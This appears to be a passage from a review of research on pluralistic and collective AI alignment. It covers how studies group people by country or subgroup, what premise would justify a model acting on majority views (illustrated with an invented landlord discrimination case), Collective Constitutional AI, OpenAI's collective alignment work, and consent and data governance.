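Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 papers on pluralistic alignment and related subjects. They found 29 that tested one of the three forms of pluralism against the answers of a specified group of people. The table counts these tests, and a paper can appear in more than one cell.

| | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | 4 | 0 | 0 |
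| Steerable pluralism | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional pluralism | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Countries and regions account for 17 of the 38 entries, the most of any column. A paper counted as a subgroup test only if it compared the model's answers with those of the subgroup, so papers that used age or religion only in their prompts did not count.

None of the eligible papers tested whether a model covers the reasonable views within a country or subgroup. A chatbot could include every view common among Americans and still omit one common in Nigeria, or among Nigerian Muslims. Wu and Bodhwani propose asking several well-sampled groups the same question and recording which views each group considers relevant or defensible. A chatbot's answers could then indicate which views many groups share and which are held mainly by one.

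The table shows where evidence exists, but not which approach works. The papers were classified only once, without a second coder, and some could fit in other categories. Yang and colleagues, for instance, describe their study of creative writing as distributional pluralism, but the review counts it under Overton pluralism because it measured coverage.

### The objection to fixed groups

Some researchers think that replacing countries with smaller categories would repeat the mistake. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) examined the limitations that researchers acknowledged in 57 papers on culture and language technology. Of these papers, 36 percent used nationality as a stand-in for culture, and 28 percent acknowledged that their stand-in was too coarse to capture differences within a group.

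They compare this with the history of sociolinguistics, the study of language in society. Early researchers sorted speakers by categories such as class and gender. Later ones studied communities closely to find out which groups mattered locally, but still treated membership as fixed. More recent researchers study how people express different identities in different situations. A nurse in Berlin with Turkish parents may expect one kind of politeness at work and another at a family dinner, so a model can't determine how to address her from a single label.

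Zhou and colleagues also argue that datasets mined from online discussions of culture, such as CultureBank, mainly record stereotypes. A comment that people in the American Midwest call a soft drink "pop" is evidence of what people believe about Midwesterners, while hearing Midwesterners use the word is evidence of how they speak. The distinction is useful, but such beliefs can be accurate, so it is a reason to check the comments against what members of the group do rather than discard them all.

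This view of culture explains why labels fail but makes it hard to define a target in advance. Zhou and colleagues suggest finding groups in the data instead of imposing them, much as OvertonBench grouped people who voted alike. But a group that software finds may not be a real community, so researchers should check that it reappears in new samples and helps predict answers to new questions.

Zhou and colleagues add that much of this research would be better understood as localization, or adapting a product to a particular setting, than as an attempt to understand culture. For that more modest goal, the country is often a suitable group to represent.

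### Countries for sampling, other groups for analysis

Supporters of using countries can argue that it is practical because most large value surveys sample people by country, and laws, schools and public services usually differ between countries. Borders also affect how people think, and Palikot and colleagues cite North and South Korea as an example.

Languages, religions and communities cross national borders, and a national average can barely reflect a minority's views. If 5 percent of a country belongs to a religious minority whose average answer on a ten-point question is 2 points higher than everyone else's, the minority raises the national average by only 0.1 points.

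A developer can use national samples without treating the nation as the group to represent. Respondents to the European Social Survey report their religion, so a researcher can combine the answers of Muslims from all 30 countries and compare them with each other and with those of other people in their own countries. The researcher would need to weight the national samples by population and would still miss Muslims in countries outside the survey.

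The best grouping will depend on the question. Country will probably matter most for advice about pensions. Religion may matter more for a message of condolence, though what the grieving person has said about their beliefs should matter more than either. Developers could test groupings by setting aside some respondents, predicting their answers from country alone, and then seeing which of religion, language or education improves the predictions when added.

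## Who decides which views a model should honor

A developer who has found the right grouping and sampled every group well knows what people think, but still has to decide what the model should do about it. Much of the case for better cultural data rests on an argument like this:

1. Most people in a group hold a certain view.
2. The data record that view accurately.
3. Therefore a model that serves the group should act on it.

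Accurate data can establish which views people hold. Concluding that a model should act on those views requires another premise, such as "a model should act on whatever most people in the group believe," which better sampling can't supply.

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that what people do and believe can't settle what AI ought to do, because people could be mistaken. He adds that choosing the data also involves a moral judgment, since someone has to decide whether to include the behavior of plainly unethical people.

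In a hypothetical country, a perfectly accurate survey shows that 80 percent of adults think it is acceptable for landlords to turn away members of a religious minority, and that this minority makes up 5 percent of the population. A landlord there asks a chatbot to write a polite letter rejecting a family because of their religion.

If a model should act on whatever most people believe, the chatbot should write the letter. Few supporters of community data would accept that, so they need a different premise. (The survey is still useful, because a family looking for a home needs to know how common the attitude is.)

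Gabriel finds it appealing to align AI with the principles of justice that a society itself endorses, but thinks developers may have to set limits where a practice is oppressive, even if it is widely supported. Asking the minority wouldn't necessarily settle the matter either. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to expect little. Even if half the minority told interviewers that the landlords' practice was acceptable, it could still be harmful.

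### Five answers to the missing premise

**Majority support** has arguments in its favor despite the landlord's letter. When a majority decides, more people live under rules they have endorsed, and everyone's vote counts equally. Condorcet's jury theorem provides a mathematical argument as well. If each of 1,001 voters independently has a 55 percent chance of picking the right answer, the majority will be right about 99.9 percent of the time.

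If each voter has only a 45 percent chance of being right, however, the majority will be right about 0.1 percent of the time. A widespread prejudice can lower voters' chances this way, and it also makes their errors less independent. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, add that the theorem assumes there is a right answer. People often propose a vote because they doubt that one exists.

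Sorensen and colleagues suggest a minimum threshold of support as one way to decide which answers are reasonable, which would allow more than one view to qualify. In the invented country, a 10 percent threshold would admit both the majority's view and the view that landlords must accept everyone. It would exclude any demand made only by the minority, because they are 5 percent of the population.

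**A fixed set of basic rights** would rule out some behavior whatever the survey finds. A right to equal treatment, for example, would rule out the landlord's letter. Gabriel considers human rights a promising basis, since people have defended them from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the most widely accepted rights are negative ones, such as freedom from violence, which give a model little guidance on everyday requests. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, would offer more guidance but have less support worldwide.

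Someone also has to choose the rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that even moral philosophers, legal scholars and medical ethicists would not all agree on any list of values. A country's majority could therefore see the chosen rights as imposed by outsiders. This objection is serious for a long and detailed list but weaker for a short one that protects people from harm by others, because the family the landlords rejected also lives in the country and never agreed to the landlords' norm.

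Gabriel prefers answers based on a fair procedure. One example is the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Anyone who might turn out to belong to the minority has a good reason to reject the landlords' norm. A real vote can add legitimacy because people have endorsed the result, but real voters know which group they belong to.

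Steingrüber and Baum raise two further problems. A vote needs rules about who takes part and how votes are counted, and people can reasonably reject those rules too. The principles that everyone accepts may also be too vague to guide a model. If so, whoever fills in the details brings back the disagreement.

**The user's own choice** works well when it mainly affects the user. Someone who wants recipes that follow a strict religious diet doesn't need a majority's approval. The landlord's choice, by contrast, affects the family.

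To defend users, Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an assistant that refuses to buy meat because of the values its developer chose. They argue that this coerces users only if they have no practical alternative, such as another assistant or a trip to the shop. They recommend safeguards against AI monopolies and models that all have similar values. A variety of models protects users, but it wouldn't help the rejected family, since the landlord could find a model that would write the letter.

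The answers also have different consequences for the three kinds of pluralism.

| Basis for the decision | Distributional pluralism | Overton pluralism | Steerable pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority support | The model gives only the majority's answer, which defeats the purpose | The model presents only the majority's view | Users can choose only perspectives that most people accept |
| Minimum threshold | The model drops rare answers and rescales the rest | The model presents every view above the threshold | Users can choose any perspective above the threshold |
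| Floor of rights | The model drops answers that violate a right | The model can report such views but does not present them as acceptable | The model won't use a perspective to help violate someone's rights |
| Fair procedure | The public helps choose the reference population | The public helps decide what counts as reasonable | The public helps set the limits |
| User's choice | The user names the population | The user decides whether to see a range of views | The user names any perspective |

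Without a minimum set of rights to uphold, a model that matched the country's opinions would side with the landlord 80 percent of the time, and a model that users could steer would write the letter whenever he asked. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers must disallow some perspectives, such as hate speech, and that deciding where to draw the line can be subjective or arbitrary.

These answers can work together. A few minimum rules could cover serious harm to other people, a public procedure could set the model's default behavior, and users could decide the rest. Gabriel also thinks such approaches can be combined, and Steingrüber and Baum favor a mix of expert judgment and public input.

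### Collective Constitutional AI

A developer can ask people how a model should behave instead of inferring it from their opinions about God or abortion. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried this at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, with a partner organization called the Collective Intelligence Project. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution, and training then favors the responses that fit it better. The experiment went as follows:

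1. **Recruit people.** A survey company supplied 1,002 American adults, chosen to reflect the population's age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI.
2. **Collect rules and votes.** Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, and moderators kept 275.
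3. **Find common ground.** Software divided participants into two groups by how they voted. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that did.
4. **Write the constitution.** The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723. After merging duplicates, they had 75 principles.
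5. **Train two models.** One learned from the public's constitution and the other from Anthropic's. Everything else was the same.

Multiplying the shares gives each group some protection against the other. Suppose one group contains 70 percent of participants. If 95 percent of that group and 60 percent of the other agree with a statement, overall support is 84.5 percent, but the score is 0.57 and the statement fails. If 86 percent of each group agree, overall support is barely higher, but the score is 0.74 and the statement passes.

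The protection doesn't cover a minority too small to form its own group. In the invented country, the religious minority might make up 5 percent of each voting group. A rule that every member of the minority rejected and everyone else accepted would score 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, and pass easily.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful and harmless.

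The public's model was also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American political opinion, across the spectrum from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's rules about impartiality. This would count as a failure on a test based on opinion surveys, although the model was apparently doing what participants had asked for.

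The result also depended on who took part. Anthropic's constitution had four rules against responses that might harm or offend people from non-Western or less industrialized cultures. The American participants' constitution had a rule about accepting people of different races and religions, but none about non-Western audiences. A fair vote within one country can still leave out people elsewhere who use the same model.

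Principles can also conflict. One is to choose the least harmful response, while another is to go along with the conversation "without filter". Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. They made some important choices themselves, including where to set the cutoff and how to merge statements.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

In OpenAI's CoVal dataset, each participant ranked replies to 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to check its Model Spec, the published rules for how models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80 percent of the time (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025). They disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

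That average could hide a minority who disagreed with most of the rankings. The ranking model had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, so some of the agreement may not come from the Model Spec itself.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, which a model checked against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how much participants would value recognizing indirect signs of suicidal intent.

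OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some for its next version of the Model Spec, deferring others and setting some aside. Reviewers considered risks that a person judging one conversation might not think about, such as targeted political persuasion on a large scale. Those risks are a good reason not to adopt every popular proposal automatically, but the review also meant that participants only advised the company, which made the decision. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't show participants the final proposals, and that such an automated process may not provide enough legitimacy.

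### Newer methods and current rules

A developer who infers rules from rankings alone has to guess why people ranked the replies as they did. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who chose the longer of two replies because the shorter one seemed dismissive, not because of the extra detail.

Bell and colleagues built a constitution from people's reasons for their preferences and from PRISM participants' descriptions of how AI should behave. The descriptions matter because some rules rarely come up when people compare replies. For instance, if a model already protects privacy, few annotators will have reason to mention it.

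A language model rewrote the reasons and descriptions as principles, software grouped similar ones, and the model summarized each group. The method for grouping the PRISM descriptions aimed to represent different sets of values in proportion. People preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from preferences alone, both for themselves and for general use. Models trained on the two constitutions performed about equally on benchmarks, though the new constitution emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination more. Bell and colleagues present their method as a source of candidate principles, so someone would still have to choose among them.

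*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticizes Collective Constitutional AI for offering no formal guarantees and for ignoring established results from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Gabriel warns that the theory also has limits, since its results show that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet every reasonable condition. Developers can still use it to identify which condition a voting rule fails to meet.

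AI companies have explored public input but do not seem to have adopted it in any meaningful way, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* lists Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues as its authors, along with several Claude models, and thanks Anthropic staff and external reviewers. It tells Claude to give balanced information on political questions and generally not to volunteer political opinions. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to write training data and rank possible responses, so its authors' choices affect several stages of training.

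The Model Spec says that a model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", though OpenAI notes that people could interpret this in many ways. The landlord's view is on his country's opinion spectrum, but that doesn't settle whether a model should help him act on it. OpenAI also lets users personalize models within fixed boundaries. It says it may eventually offer several sets of defaults for different value systems, in which case someone would have to decide which value systems get their own.

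### Consent, payment and control

The people who supply cultural data may have no say in how developers use it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that many people whose writing ends up in training data never consented and don't know about it. The TikTok users whose comments went into CultureBank, for example, were responding to videos, not describing their culture for an AI developer. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI knew that their votes would help set rules for a chatbot.

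Paid annotators usually know that they are contributing to a dataset, but Ziems and colleagues point out that a client or manager often chooses the values the annotators apply. If the instructions tell annotators in Kenya what counts as a respectful reply, their ratings partly reflect the client's idea of respect. Even well-paid annotators, like Community Alignment's, don't control what happens to their answers. Once a dataset is public, a contributor who changes their mind can't recall every copy, and removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult.

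Individual consent may also be insufficient when knowledge belongs to a group. One member of a community might happily describe a ceremony that its elders want to keep private. The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance released in 2019, address this problem. (They have no connection with the preference dataset called CARE.) The letters stand for:

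- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should benefit from the data.
- **Authority to control:** they should have a say in how others collect and use it.
- **Responsibility:** those who use the data should show how they support the people it comes from.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' rights and well-being should come first at every stage.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings of Māori speakers to build speech recognition tools and licenses the data only for uses that benefit Māori. This gives the community much more control than an open dataset would, but makes it harder for outside researchers to check or reuse the data. Someone also has to speak for the community, and its members may disagree about who that should be.

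### What "community-sourced" means

The term "community-sourced" describes where a dataset's content came from. Developers may be tempted to claim more, such as that the community approves of their model. Huang and colleagues avoided claiming that their participants represented the will of the American public. The table shows which claims different kinds of evidence would support.

| What the developer did | What the developer can claim |
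|---|---|
| Collected posts or answers from some members | Some people in this community say this |
| Surveyed a good probability sample about an issue | About this share of the community holds this view |
| Asked such a sample how a model should behave | About this share wants the model to behave this way |
| Let the community accept or reject the rules in a fair vote | The community approved these rules |

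Most of the datasets in this field show only that some people express a given view. Even in a fair vote, a community can approve something that wrongs people. If the invented country voted to let chatbots write the landlord's letter, the family would still be wronged, although the developer could truthfully say that the community had approved it.
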